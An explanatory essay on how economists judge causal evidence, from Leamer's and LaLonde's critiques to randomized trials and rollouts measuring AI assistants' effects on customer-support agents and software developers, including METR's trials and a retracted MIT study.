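# The credibility revolution in economics and how to judge evidence on AI uplift and productivity

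## How economists came to judge causal claims by research design

The credibility revolution is economists' name for a change in how their field studies cause and effect. Before it, an economist who wanted to know whether a policy worked would typically gather data on many places or years and estimate the policy's effect with an equation that related the outcome to the policy and a list of other variables. From the mid-1980s, a growing number of economists began by asking why some people got the policy while others did not. They trusted a simple comparison of the two groups if chance had decided who got it, but doubted that any equation could make the comparison fair if people had chosen for themselves. They prefer randomized controlled trials (RCTs), in which chance decides who or what receives the treatment, and natural experiments, in which events outside the researcher's control assign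 the treatment almost as if by chance. Researchers now run such studies to measure how access to AI affects human performance, both at work and in tasks relevant to misuse.

### Leamer's complaint

In *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, the econometrician Edward Leamer (1983) attacked the older practice. He wrote that an applied economist at a computer terminal might fit thousands of models and report only the one or few that pleased him. Each model depended on choices such as whether to include the 1950s, whether to fit a straight line or a curve, and which other variables to control for. Leamer called these choices "whimsical", and they could change the answer. As a result, he wrote, "hardly anyone takes anyone else's data analyses seriously."

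Leamer's example was whether executions deter murder. The economist Isaac Ehrlich had concluded in a 1975 paper that they do, and the US Supreme Court cited the paper in the 1976 decision that reinstated capital punishment (Angrist and Pischke, 2010, *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics*). Leamer used 1950 murder rates for 44 states. When he included every variable on his list in the equation, each additional execution was associated with thirteen fewer murders, with a standard error of seven (the typical size of the error due to chance alone). He then imagined five researchers who disagreed about which variables the equation had to include and which were optional. For each researcher, he calculated the lowest and highest estimates that any handling of the optional variables could produce.

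| Imagined researcher | Variables that must stay in | Lowest estimate (murders per execution) | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right winger | Chance of conviction, chance of execution, time served | −22.56 | −0.86 |
| Rational maximizer | Those three, plus four economic variables such as income and unemployment | −15.91 | −10.24 |
| Eye-for-an-eye | Chance of execution only | −28.66 | +1.91 |
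| Bleeding heart | The four economic variables | −25.59 | +12.37 |
| Crime of passion | The economic and the social variables | −17.32 | +4.10 |

Three of the five could report, from the same data, that executions cause murders. Leamer judged any conclusion about deterrence from these data too fragile to believe, and he proposed that economists routinely publish such ranges. This form of sensitivity analysis became known as extreme bounds analysis.

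McAleer, Pagan and Volker (1985), in *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?*, objected that the remedy was arbitrary in the same way as selective reporting. The table partly supports their objection, because the width of each range depends on which variables a researcher declares optional. Ehrlich and Liu (1999), in *Sensitivity Analyses of the Deterrence Hypothesis*, applied the method to well-known economic models to expose what they considered the method's inherent flaws.

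A more durable idea sits earlier in Leamer's paper. He split the uncertainty of an estimate into two parts. Sampling uncertainty, S, shrinks as the data grow. Misspecification uncertainty, M, comes from whatever the researcher left out or measured badly. It stays the same however large the sample gets, and the data contain no information about its size. Leamer's illustration was a room full of volunteers who measure the width of a coin with rulers. Three more rooms of volunteers will halve the standard error, but anyone who wants the true width should go and find a micrometer. Random assignment does the micrometer's job, because it brings M close to zero. (Only close, Leamer insisted, since technicians make mistakes and instruments drift, so that trials and other studies differ in degree and not in kind.)

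### Why design did more than sensitivity analysis

Angrist and Pischke, two labour economists looking back from 2010, credit better research design with most of the improvement in their field and sensitivity analysis with a modest part of it. Their complaint about Ehrlich differs from Leamer's. Ehrlich knew that murder rates might affect executions as well as the reverse, and he tried to solve this with instrumental variables, which are variables that affect the outcome only by changing the treatment. He used past police spending, total government spending, population and the nonwhite share of the population, but did not explain why any of these should change execution rates without affecting murder rates in some other way. Angrist and Pischke write that they would not have believed his estimate even if it had survived every change of sample and formula. They make the same point, that a robust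 result may have no causal meaning, about a 1997 paper by the economist Xavier Sala-i-Martin, who ran two million regressions on economic growth and found, among other things, that the Confucian share of a country's population predicts growth very robustly.

The most direct evidence for their view came from a job programme. The National Supported Work Demonstration of the mid-1970s guaranteed 9 to 18 months of work to people with very poor prospects: women on long-term welfare, and former addicts, former offenders and high-school dropouts. Unusually for a federal programme, it admitted qualified applicants at random, so LaLonde's *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (1986) could start from a trustworthy estimate of its effect. Comparison with the randomized control group showed that the programme raised women's yearly earnings by $851 and men's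 by $886, in 1982 dollars. LaLonde then set the control group aside and, as an economist without one would have done, drew comparison groups from two national surveys and applied the standard adjustments.

The estimates for the men were very inaccurate. In 1975, before they started the programme, the trainees earned $15,997 less than 2,493 male household heads from one of the surveys. After the programme, they earned $15,578 a year less. Adjusting for age, schooling and race left a gap of $8,067. Taken as the programme's effect, that would mean it did each man enormous harm. Difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time instead of levels, gave a gain of $425, or a loss of $749 once LaLonde allowed for age. Controlling for everything he could observe gave a loss of $1,228.

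LaLonde found that, in the women's data, checking earnings before the programme could lead an economist to reject an accurate estimate and accept a bad one. The old methods therefore can't be defended by arguing that such a check would have stopped any competent economist from publishing the $8,067. One comparison gave an effect of $870, within $19 of the truth, but an economist would have rejected it because the same adjustment left a gap of about $1,500 before any training. Another comparison used 118 women who were on welfare and out of work, and who closely resembled the trainees in past earnings and on most background measures. Its estimate passed the same checks as the randomized one but was about $2,100 too high.

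Non-experimental methods have improved since. In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba came close to the experimental figure for a subset of LaLonde's men by discarding survey members who resembled none of the trainees. In *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, Imbens and Xu (2025) ask whether such methods can reproduce a trial's answer and reply "sometimes they can". But when they reanalysed the data, they found that modern methods agree well with one another and still generally fail a placebo test, in which the researcher estimates the programme's "effect" on earnings from before it began and should find zero. The methods may therefore all share a bias, even though they reach the agreement Leamer asked for.

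The change in habits shows up in the terms economists use. Angrist and Pischke searched an index of the economics literature for "identification strategy", "research design" and two similar phrases, and got 19 hits for 1970–1989 and 742 for 1990–2009. "Identification" here means the argument that a comparison in the data equals a causal effect, and the assumptions that argument needs.

### Potential outcomes and selection bias

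Economists state that argument in a notation that the statistician Jerzy Neyman devised for randomized experiments and Donald Rubin extended to other data. Each person has two potential outcomes: Y(1), the outcome with the treatment, and Y(0), the outcome without it. For a man in LaLonde's sample, these are his 1978 earnings if he went through the programme and if he did not. The effect on him is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both outcomes, and for a man who took part, the missing Y(0) is the counterfactual. The average treatment effect is E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E is the average over a population.

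Now take the comparison that anyone would make first, the average outcome of users minus the average outcome of non-users. Adding and subtracting the users' average Y(0) splits it in two:

E[Y | users] − E[Y | non-users] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | users] + (E[Y(0) | users] − E[Y(0) | non-users])

The first term on the right is the average effect on the users. The term in round brackets is selection bias, which is how much the two groups would have differed if nobody had received the treatment. In LaLonde's data, selection bias was much larger than the effect. The randomized control group earned $5,090 in 1978, which estimates what the trainees would have earned without the programme. The survey men earned $21,542. Selection bias was therefore about −$16,450 and the effect was +$886, which add up to almost exactly the raw gap of −$15,578.

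Random assignment removes the term in brackets because the result of a lottery does not depend on anyone's Y(0). Both groups then have the same average Y(0) in expectation, and since the treated are a random draw from everyone in the trial, the effect on them is also the average treatment effect for all participants. Any single draw can still leave the groups unbalanced. Leamer pointed out that a random draw can by bad luck put all the fertilized plots of a farm under the trees. The standard error measures how far such luck is likely to move an estimate, and researchers compare the groups' characteristics before treatment to check for an unlucky draw.

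### Being offered a treatment and taking it

Researchers can often randomize only who is offered a treatment. Suppose a firm randomly picks half its staff and offers them an AI assistant. Of those offered it, 60% use it, as do 20% of the others. Average output, counting both users and non-users, is 8% higher in the half that got the offer. This 8% is called the intention-to-treat effect. It is the effect of being offered the treatment, whether or not people use it.

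The offer raised use by 40 percentage points. If it affects output only through use, the whole 8% gain came from the 40% of staff whose behaviour the offer changed, and the effect on them is 8% ÷ 0.40 = 20% of average output. Economists call this the local average treatment effect, which is the average effect on people who take up the treatment because they were offered it. The calculation also assumes that nobody who would otherwise use the assistant avoids it because the firm offers it. Angrist and Pischke describe the same ratio in a study of class size, where the jump in test scores at an enrolment cutoff, divided by the change in class size there, gives the effect of class size on scores.

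The 20% estimate depends heavily on the proviso about use. If the offer came with a training day that by itself raised everyone's output by 2%, the assistant would account for only 6 of the 8 percentage points, and the true figure would be 15%, not 20%. Nobody could detect the mistake from output and usage figures alone. The 20% also does not apply to the fifth of staff who would have used the assistant anyway, or to the two fifths who turn it down. It is less precise too, because a margin of error of 4 points on the 8% becomes 10 points after the division. A manager deciding whether to buy licences for everyone mostly needs the 8%.

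### Validity and power

A well-identified estimate can still fail to support the claims people base on it. Economists took much of their vocabulary for describing this problem from social scientists such as Donald Campbell and Thomas Cook. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) builds on the same framework.

A study has internal validity if it correctly identifies the effect for its own participants and setting. Randomization balances the groups at the start, but people drop out. In the job programme, 72% of the treated and 68% of the controls completed the interview scheduled for the 27th month. If the missing people differed between the groups, the remaining participants were no longer balanced, which could bias the estimate. LaLonde thought any such bias was probably small.

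External validity is whether the effect holds for other people, tasks, settings and times. STAR, a large experiment in Tennessee, cut class sizes from roughly 25 to 15 and raised achievement. The experiment cannot show whether a cut from 40 to 30 would do the same, or whether either cut would work outside Tennessee.

A study has construct validity if it measures what its claim is about. In the 1970s the US government tested income-support plans on families in Seattle, Denver and Gary, partly to learn how support changes the amount people work. Participants systematically misreported their income, so the recorded figures mixed changes in work with changes in what families chose to report.

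Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. LaLonde's estimate for men, $886, had a standard error of $476. If the true effect were $886, a trial that precise would find it statistically significant at the usual 5% level only about 46% of the time. To reach 80%, a common target, the trial would have needed a little over twice as many men. A finding of "no significant effect" from a trial with low power is therefore poor evidence that a treatment does nothing.

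### The dispute over design

The journal that published Angrist and Pischke's essay printed several comments alongside it. Most of the objections were familiar, so the essay had tried to answer them in advance.

Some economists objected to the confidence placed in design-based work. Michael Keane (2010), in *A Structural Perspective on the Experimentalist School*, complained that it conveys a "false sense of certainty". In a companion article, *Structural vs. atheoretic approaches to econometrics* (2010), he argued that every method relies on prior assumptions and that the rival schools differ mainly in how openly they state them. Sims (2010), in *But Economics Is Not an Experimental Science*, argued that natural experiments are not experiments but rhetorical devices that economists often invoke to avoid real econometric difficulties. Leamer (2010), in *Tantalus on the Road to Asymptopia*,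 at first admired the case for randomization, then suspected himself of "irrational exuberance" and stood by his 1983 argument.

Defenders of research design reply that its assumptions concern how people came to receive the treatment, which outsiders can often check. Israeli schools cap classes at 40, so a cohort of 41 usually becomes two small classes while a cohort of 39 stays together. Joshua Angrist and Victor Lavy used that drop in class size to estimate how small classes affect achievement. Chile has a similar rule at 45, and class sizes there drop just as sharply. But Miguel Urquiola and Eric Verhoogen found that household characteristics also differed considerably on either side of the Chilean cutoffs, probably because wealthier parents sought out the schools just past them. Both sides of the debate can cite this case, because the label "natural experiment" did not guarantee a valid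 comparison, as Sims warned, but a fairly simple check caught the problem. Keane's point also still holds, because some assumptions are hard to check, including the one about offers and use.

Other critics say that the search for clean designs leads economists to small questions. Angrist and Pischke reply that a narrow setting can answer a broad question. For example, Ernst Fehr and Lorenz Goette randomized temporary pay rises among bicycle messengers in Zurich to measure how readily people shift their working hours toward better-paid periods, a quantity that theories of labour supply depend on. The reply is a good one, but it does not help with questions for which nobody can find a clean comparison, and Angrist and Pischke concede that progress in macroeconomics has been slower.

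A related criticism is that a trial can show an effect without showing its mechanism, and that nobody can predict what an untried policy would do without knowing the mechanism. Keane's school prefers structural models, which allow such predictions by spelling out how people and firms make decisions. Company mergers are the hard case for design-based research, because a regulator must rule on a merger before it happens and a design-based study can only come afterwards. Angrist and Pischke accept this but ask whether the models predict well. The record they cite is mixed at best, and in one study of airline mergers, simulations predicted later ticket prices poorly. They add that medicine has long relied on treatments whose workings nobody understood. It seems fair to ask for evidence that the models predict well, which applies LaLonde's test to structural models, but a regulator with no comparable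 past merger to study will still need some model.

The most serious objection is that an effect found in one setting may not hold in another. The economist Angus Deaton raised it in 2009, and developed it with the philosopher Nancy Cartwright in *Understanding and Misunderstanding Randomized Controlled Trials* (2018). They argue that a trial's result depends on other factors present where it took place, so applying it elsewhere requires knowing why the treatment worked. Angrist and Pischke had already accepted that every causal estimate is local, and added that a structural model estimated on the same data is no less local. Their remedy is to accumulate estimates from many settings. For example, studies of class size in several advanced countries, across different grades and subjects, mostly find that reducing a class by ten pupils raises test scores by 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations.

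Leamer's 1983 algebra shows when accumulating studies helps. Averaging two studies with independent biases halves the misspecification variance M, but averaging two that share a bias leaves M unchanged. The treatment must also stay much the same from study to study, and few technologies are as stable over decades as a class of fifteen pupils.

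## Rollouts and field experiments inside firms

Firms seldom give everyone a new tool at once. They run short of licences or trainers, or want a trial first, so for a few months some employees have the tool while colleagues in the same job do not. Much of the evidence on AI at work comes from comparing these two groups. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which first circulated as a working paper in 2023, is an early and influential example.

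### A rollout in customer support

The study covers 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by text chat for a large seller of business software. Most worked in the Philippines, and their customers were small-business owners in the United States. The assistant ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. It followed each chat and suggested replies that the agent could send, edit or ignore. Its developers had trained it on the company's past chats, giving extra weight to those of top performers.

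Most agents who got the assistant got it between autumn 2020 and the following winter, after attending a three-hour online training session. Only two people ran these sessions, both with other full-time duties, and the company stopped adding agents once it reached the number in its contract. Managers also sent members of the same team to different sessions so that customers would not be left waiting. In the average team, 5% of agents had access in October 2020 and 70% in January 2021. The argument for treating the timing as close to random is based on these constraints, since whether an agent started in November or January depended a good deal on when the trainers were available.

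Managers also decided which agents got the assistant and when, and the agents they picked were already better, resolving 2.0 issues an hour before they had the assistant, compared with 1.7 for agents who never got it. With the assistant they resolved 2.5, so part of the gap between 2.5 and 1.7 is selection bias.

Difference-in-differences deals with that bias by comparing changes. In this example the 1.9 is invented and the other three levels are close to the study's averages:

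| Issues resolved per hour | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents given the assistant | 2.0 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
| Agents without it | 1.7 | 1.9 | +0.2 |
| Difference | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.3 |

The estimated effect is 0.3 issues an hour. It is correct if the first group would also have improved by 0.2 without the assistant, which is called the parallel-trends assumption. An event-study plot partly checks this assumption by showing the gap between the two groups for each month before and after the start date, relative to a baseline. If the gap is steady beforehand and widens when the assistant is introduced, the assumption looks more believable. If the first group was already pulling ahead, it looks doubtful. The plot can't separate the assistant's effect from the effects of anything else that changed in the same month.

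Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that productivity jumped in the first month with the assistant, rose slightly in the second, and then levelled off. When they adjusted only for calendar month and location, the assistant seemed to add 0.47 resolved issues an hour, or 24%. When they compared each agent with their own past and adjusted for time in the job, the figure fell to 0.30, or 15%. So more than a third of the first estimate came from differences between agents.

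Managers might have given stronger agents access first, so the researchers also replaced each agent's own start date with the date when the first person on the agent's team got access. If favouritism had inflated the original estimate, this version should have given a smaller effect, but it gave a larger one, 0.55. This is reassuring about the direction of the effect, but less so about its size. The company had also run a small randomized pilot with about 50 agents, but the records of who was in its control group were unavailable. The researchers could therefore only compare the treated agents with everyone else who lacked the assistant, which loses the benefit of randomization.

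### Why staggered starts can mislead

When people start using an AI assistant at different times, a standard regression compares some new users with people who already have it. Suppose the assistant adds 10 units of output in a user's first month and 20 in each later month. One group starts in month 2 and another in month 3. Between months 2 and 3, output rises by 10 units in both groups, so comparing them gives an estimated effect of zero for the late group, when the true effect is 10. The regression averages comparisons like this with sound ones, so its overall estimate can be far too low.

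Econometricians have since developed estimators that compare new starters only with people who have not started yet. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried several and got similar estimates, as one would expect when the effect appears quickly and then stays constant.

The gains varied widely between agents. Agents in the bottom fifth on past performance gained 36%, while those in the top fifth showed no significant gain. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. With the assistant, the most skilled agents resolved a slightly smaller share of their chats and got slightly lower customer ratings. The researchers attribute the uneven gains to the assistant passing on habits that the best agents already have.

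### A randomized test at Alibaba

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, in January and February 2024. It covered 5,940 customer-service agents, all with less than a year in the job. About half were randomly assigned an assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution, but only in the opening stage of a chat. Over four weeks, the agents handled about 2.56 million chats.

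Access cut the time needed to identify the problem by 8.2%, or about three seconds, and the length of the whole chat by 1.1%. Average ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days did not change. Ni and colleagues point out that Alibaba's rules on what agents may offer stayed the same, so conversations could improve without improving outcomes. Agents used the suggestions in only about 29% of chats on an average day, and the estimated effects of use are roughly four times those of access.

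In both studies, weaker agents gained most and the best agents' quality slipped. On average, the American company's chats got 8.5% shorter but its customers were no more satisfied than before, while at Alibaba satisfaction rose a little and chats barely shortened.

Some of Alibaba's subgroup estimates look too large. Ni and colleagues sorted agents into fifths by their ratings in the four weeks before the experiment. They estimated that access to AI raised ratings by 0.81 points in the bottom fifth and lowered them by 0.28 in the top fifth. But an agent's ratings will usually rise after an unlucky month and fall after a lucky one, with or without AI. Randomization corrects for this only if the analysis compares treated agents with control agents from the same fifth. The paper's main equation adjusts for the calendar day but not for a separate trend in each fifth. If the estimates by fifth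 do the same, both are partly due to regression to the mean.

Other evidence also supports the decline among the top agents, though. Their customers returned with the same problem 0.9 percentage points more often, and the agents who used the tool seem to have spent longer in other chats before returning to a customer.

### A coding assistant that many developers ignored

Randomly assigning access to a tool doesn't help much in measuring its effect if people don't use it. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Each company gave randomly chosen developers access, or earlier access, to GitHub Copilot, which at the time completed code as the developer typed. The outcome was the number of pull requests, or sets of code changes that developers submit for colleagues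 to review.

At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks of the experiment, in September 2022. Two reminder emails the following February brought the figure to 42.5%. By then ChatGPT had made such tools famous, the control group was asking for Copilot too, and in April Microsoft gave it to them. The two groups therefore differed much in their use of Copilot for only a few weeks. Output was also very uneven, since in most weeks, most developers submitted no pull requests.

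Combining the three companies, Cui and colleagues estimate that Copilot raised pull requests by 26% among those who took it up because of the offer (a local average treatment effect). The standard error is 10.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%. Microsoft's result carries almost two thirds of the weight:

| Company | Estimated effect of use on pull requests | Standard error |
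|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | +27% | 13 |
| Accenture | +18% | 19 |
| Unnamed manufacturer | +54% | 43 |
| Combined | +26% | 10 |

A second experiment at Accenture ended early when the company laid off 42% of the participants. Its estimate was −39%, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Including this experiment lowers the combined estimate to 21%.

The same data allow a small version of LaLonde's test of non-experimental methods. Cui and colleagues also ran a difference-in-differences that compared developers who started using Copilot with those who had not, regardless of the lottery's result. The combined estimate was 6%, with a standard error of under 2 percentage points. The estimate for Microsoft was well below the experimental one (8% against 27%), and the estimate for Accenture was well above it (53% against 18%). The two methods average over somewhat different users, and the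 experimental estimates are noisy, so bias may not explain all of the gaps. Still, a researcher with only the difference-in-differences would have reported a small effect with great confidence. This problem is more serious when employees choose their own start date than in the customer-support rollout, where the training schedule largely determined when people started.

### Whether more code means more output

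Cui and colleagues argue that the size of a pull request stays fairly stable within a company. That is plausible only if management hasn't set a target for the number of pull requests. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told staff to use AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3.

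It is less clear how much of this doubling AI caused, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them. The main estimate from He and colleagues, which removes whatever affected all developers in a given month, is an increase of 46%. Of that, about 12% comes when a developer first uses AI. The rest is associated with accumulated use, but this reasoning is partly circular, because people who ship more code also accumulate more AI-written code.

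The choice of estimator matters here in a way it did not in customer support. A standard regression puts the average effect of adoption at 42%. Two of the newer estimators give about 14% and 18%, and neither estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these estimates are too low, because the methods attribute a surge in early 2026 to general changes over time, while they believe it came from AI. They may be right, but nearly everyone was using AI by then, so the data include few non-users for comparison.

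The developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Working days increased only slightly. But the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the number per reviewer doubled. The share that the company later reversed did not rise, but this measure would not detect code that works but is hard to maintain.

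In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the gains from writing code through to releasing software, using the public activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who was similarly active in the same week a year earlier, before undetected AI use was common. With the full set of tools, including agents that work unsupervised, adopters wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. Commits, or saved sets of changes, rose by 180%. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50%, and releases, the packaged versions meant for users, rose by 30%.

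Demirer and colleagues interpret this as a bottleneck in which people still have to review, combine and launch what AI writes. Data from four app marketplaces are consistent with that interpretation. The number of new apps rose in most of the marketplaces, but use of new apps in their first three months did not. The same pattern would appear if the new apps were poor quality or if users were slow to find them, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

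The 180% figure also needs careful reading because it averages each developer's percentage change. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55% but their combined output rises by 11%. The releases figure covers only developers who had already published a release in the weeks before adopting, a minority of the sample. Self-selection is another concern, because people may pick up a new tool just as they begin a busy period. To test for this, the researchers applied the same method to two non-AI coding tools and found very small effects.

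### Carrying an estimate to another firm

A manager at another firm might start by adjusting for the mix of staff. In the 2023 version of the customer-support study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported an average gain of 14%, with a gain of 34% for novice and low-skilled agents and almost none for experienced ones. Treating "almost none" as zero, the manager would expect a gain of about 7% (0.20 × 34%) if 20% of the firm's agents are novices, and about 20% (0.60 × 34%) if 60% are.

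These forecasts assume that a novice gains the same 34% anywhere and that novices and experienced agents start out equally productive. The second assumption is false. In the study, new agents resolved about 1.8 issues an hour, and agents without the assistant reached about 2.5 after eight to ten months. Weighting by output instead of headcount corrects for this difference and lowers the forecasts to about 5% and 18%.

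The first assumption is the most worrying, because the assistant learned from the company's best agents, and a firm made up mostly of novices may have few good chats to learn from. Alibaba provides a rough test of the reweighting. All its agents had less than a year's experience, so the reweighting would predict a large effect, but access to the tool shortened their chats by only 1.1%. Reweighting by staff mix doesn't account for the other differences at Alibaba, where the tool worked in a different part of the chat, the problems were simpler, and agents often ignored the tool.

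A well-identified estimate of an old AI tool's effect may still be of little use for predicting the effect of a new one. GPT-3 and the Copilot of 2022 are far weaker than current systems. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the autocomplete tools of 2022 raised commits by about 40%, and that the increase was 140% once developers added the interactive agents of 2025.

Firms that agree to be studied may also be unusual. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Hunt Allcott, 2015) examined 111 randomized trials of a programme that sent American households reports on their energy use. Predictions based on the first ten sites substantially overstated the savings at the next 101, even when they used detailed data on the households. The utilities that signed up early tended to serve more environmentally minded customers, who responded more to the reports, and they began with the households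 that used the most energy. Each trial was sound, but more trials at early adopters would not have corrected the predictions.

The firms in the AI studies may be atypical for similar reasons. Microsoft owns GitHub, which sells Copilot. Alibaba built the assistant it tested. The customer-support company was a client of the assistant's supplier, which worked with the researchers. The company that set out to double its pull requests gave developers AI tools without spending limits, and He and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper bound. Selection can also work against the tool. Microsoft's experiment began before most developers had heard of AI assistants, and low interest made the tool's effect harder to detect.

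### A paper that MIT disowned

All of this assumes that the data are real. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a paper about a large American company that had supposedly given its scientists access, in random order, to an AI tool for discovering materials. The Decoder's *MIT says a high profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted* reports that the paper claimed AI-assisted teams produced 44% more new materials, 39% more patents and 17% more product innovations. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* records that the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service both referred to the paper.

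In May 2025 MIT disowned the paper after an internal review. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, who were thanked in the paper, said in MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* that they had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". The paper described a randomized rollout to about a thousand scientists, which would have been among the best designs in this literature, so readers who judged the paper by its design had good reason to believe it.

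Outsiders could not check the data because the company was anonymous and its records were private. Genuine studies often have the same weakness. He and colleagues published their code but cannot share the company's data. The journal version of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* comes with data files. LaLonde's job-training data have been open to other researchers for decades, so Imbens and Xu could still find something new in them in 2025.

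## Randomized trials of software developers

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has published the data from two randomized trials of software developers. In the first, which ran from February to June 2025, METR found that the AI tools of the time slowed experienced developers down.

### METR's trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

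Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on that task. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, among the strongest models available at the time. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without.

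METR wanted to know the percentage change in the time a task takes:

S = E[time with AI allowed] ÷ E[time with AI not allowed] − 1

If tasks take 100 minutes on average without AI and 80 with it, S is −20%. METR estimated S at +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. This is an intention-to-treat effect because developers who were allowed to use AI didn't have to. They didn't use it in about 16% of the AI-allowed tasks whose screen recordings METR labelled.

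Dividing the average time with AI allowed by the average time without it gives a slowdown of 34%. Judging by the developers' forecasts, the tasks on which AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder, so Becker and colleagues used a regression that adjusts for difficulty. The adjustment is sound because the developers made their forecasts before the random assignment. It nearly halves the estimate, which shows how much chance can matter in a sample of 246 tasks that range from minutes to hours.

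Fixing the list of tasks in advance avoids a weakness of the company experiments that counted pull requests, since developers can raise that count by splitting up their work. However, developers can still vary in how thoroughly they do each task. With AI allowed, they wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work. If the extra lines were useful, some of the additional time went into useful work. But the quality of the pull requests looked similar with and without AI, and the time spent on revisions after review differed little.

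Sixteen developers were enough to find an effect because each one worked both with and without AI, so differences in skill largely cancelled out. An interval this wide implies that the trial had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true time saving of 20% or a true slowdown of 25%. The trial was therefore a good test of whether AI gave these developers a large speed-up, but it estimated the size of the slowdown imprecisely.

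More tasks per developer would have narrowed the interval but revealed little about other developers. Suppose the effect of AI varies between developers with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. The average for 16 developers will typically differ from the average for all developers by 6 points (24 ÷ √16), however many tasks each completes. Even this calculation assumes a random sample, whereas METR found its participants through professional networks and by contacting active contributors.

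### The gap between felt and measured speed

Before the tasks were randomly assigned, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the study, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%, but it had actually increased it by about 19%. Outside experts' forecasts were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The developers were reasonably good at judging how long work takes. Their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, which they had recorded themselves. But a developer who has just finished a task with AI can only guess how long it would have taken without AI.

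### Explanations for the slowdown

Becker and colleagues used surveys, interviews and screen recordings to examine 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear answer for the other ten. According to the five supported explanations, the developers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, while the AI performed poorly on large, complex code and lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. Its output was also unreliable, and developers accepted less than 44% of it. They kept using it anyway, probably because they expected it to help.

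According to METR, participants who said the experiment had led them to use AI more than normal slowed down about as much as those who reported normal use. Those who said AI had expanded the scope of their tasks slowed down less than the rest. Inexperience might also explain the slowdown, since only 44% of participants had used Cursor before, but those with prior experience slowed down by a similar amount, and METR saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use.

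These answers are weaker than they sound, because splitting 16 people into two groups leaves so few in each that groups described as "similar" could still differ greatly. Becker and colleagues call the analysis speculative. The answers also do not rule out that developers gave up some speed for comfort. Some found work with AI less effortful, and many kept using Cursor after the study.

Becker and colleagues write that their result is consistent with large speed-ups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, and that better models might soon help even the developers they studied. The 19% slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025, which are now far out of date.

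### The follow-up and the loss of the control group

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, including agents that can carry out a whole task on their own. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. METR (2026) reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*:

| Participants | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
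|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the follow-up's intervals include zero. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but it bases this partly on conversations with them and calls its data "only very weak evidence" of the size of the speedup.

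The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have to do half their tasks by hand. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One explained, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours", meaning those that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.

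The resulting bias could be large. Suppose, for illustration, that AI saves 5% of the time on 70% of a developer's work and 50% on the other 30%, which the developer keeps out of the trial. The trial would then find a 5% saving, but the saving across all the work would be 0.70 × 5% + 0.30 × 50% = 18.5%. If the developer kept out only a tenth of the work, the overall saving would be 9.5%. METR thinks that selection affected a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but AI probably matters most for those developers and tasks.

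The coin flips are still fair if a developer withholds tasks, so the 5% is still correct for the tasks that the developer submitted. Abandoning tasks after the flip, however, threatens internal validity. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI on it, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. If developers abandoned the longest of these tasks, the average time without AI came out too low, which made AI look less useful than it was.

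Time also became harder to measure, because developers often turned to something else while an agent worked on a task and then struggled to say how long the task had taken. A trial that times tasks one by one may miss much of the benefit of running several agents at once.

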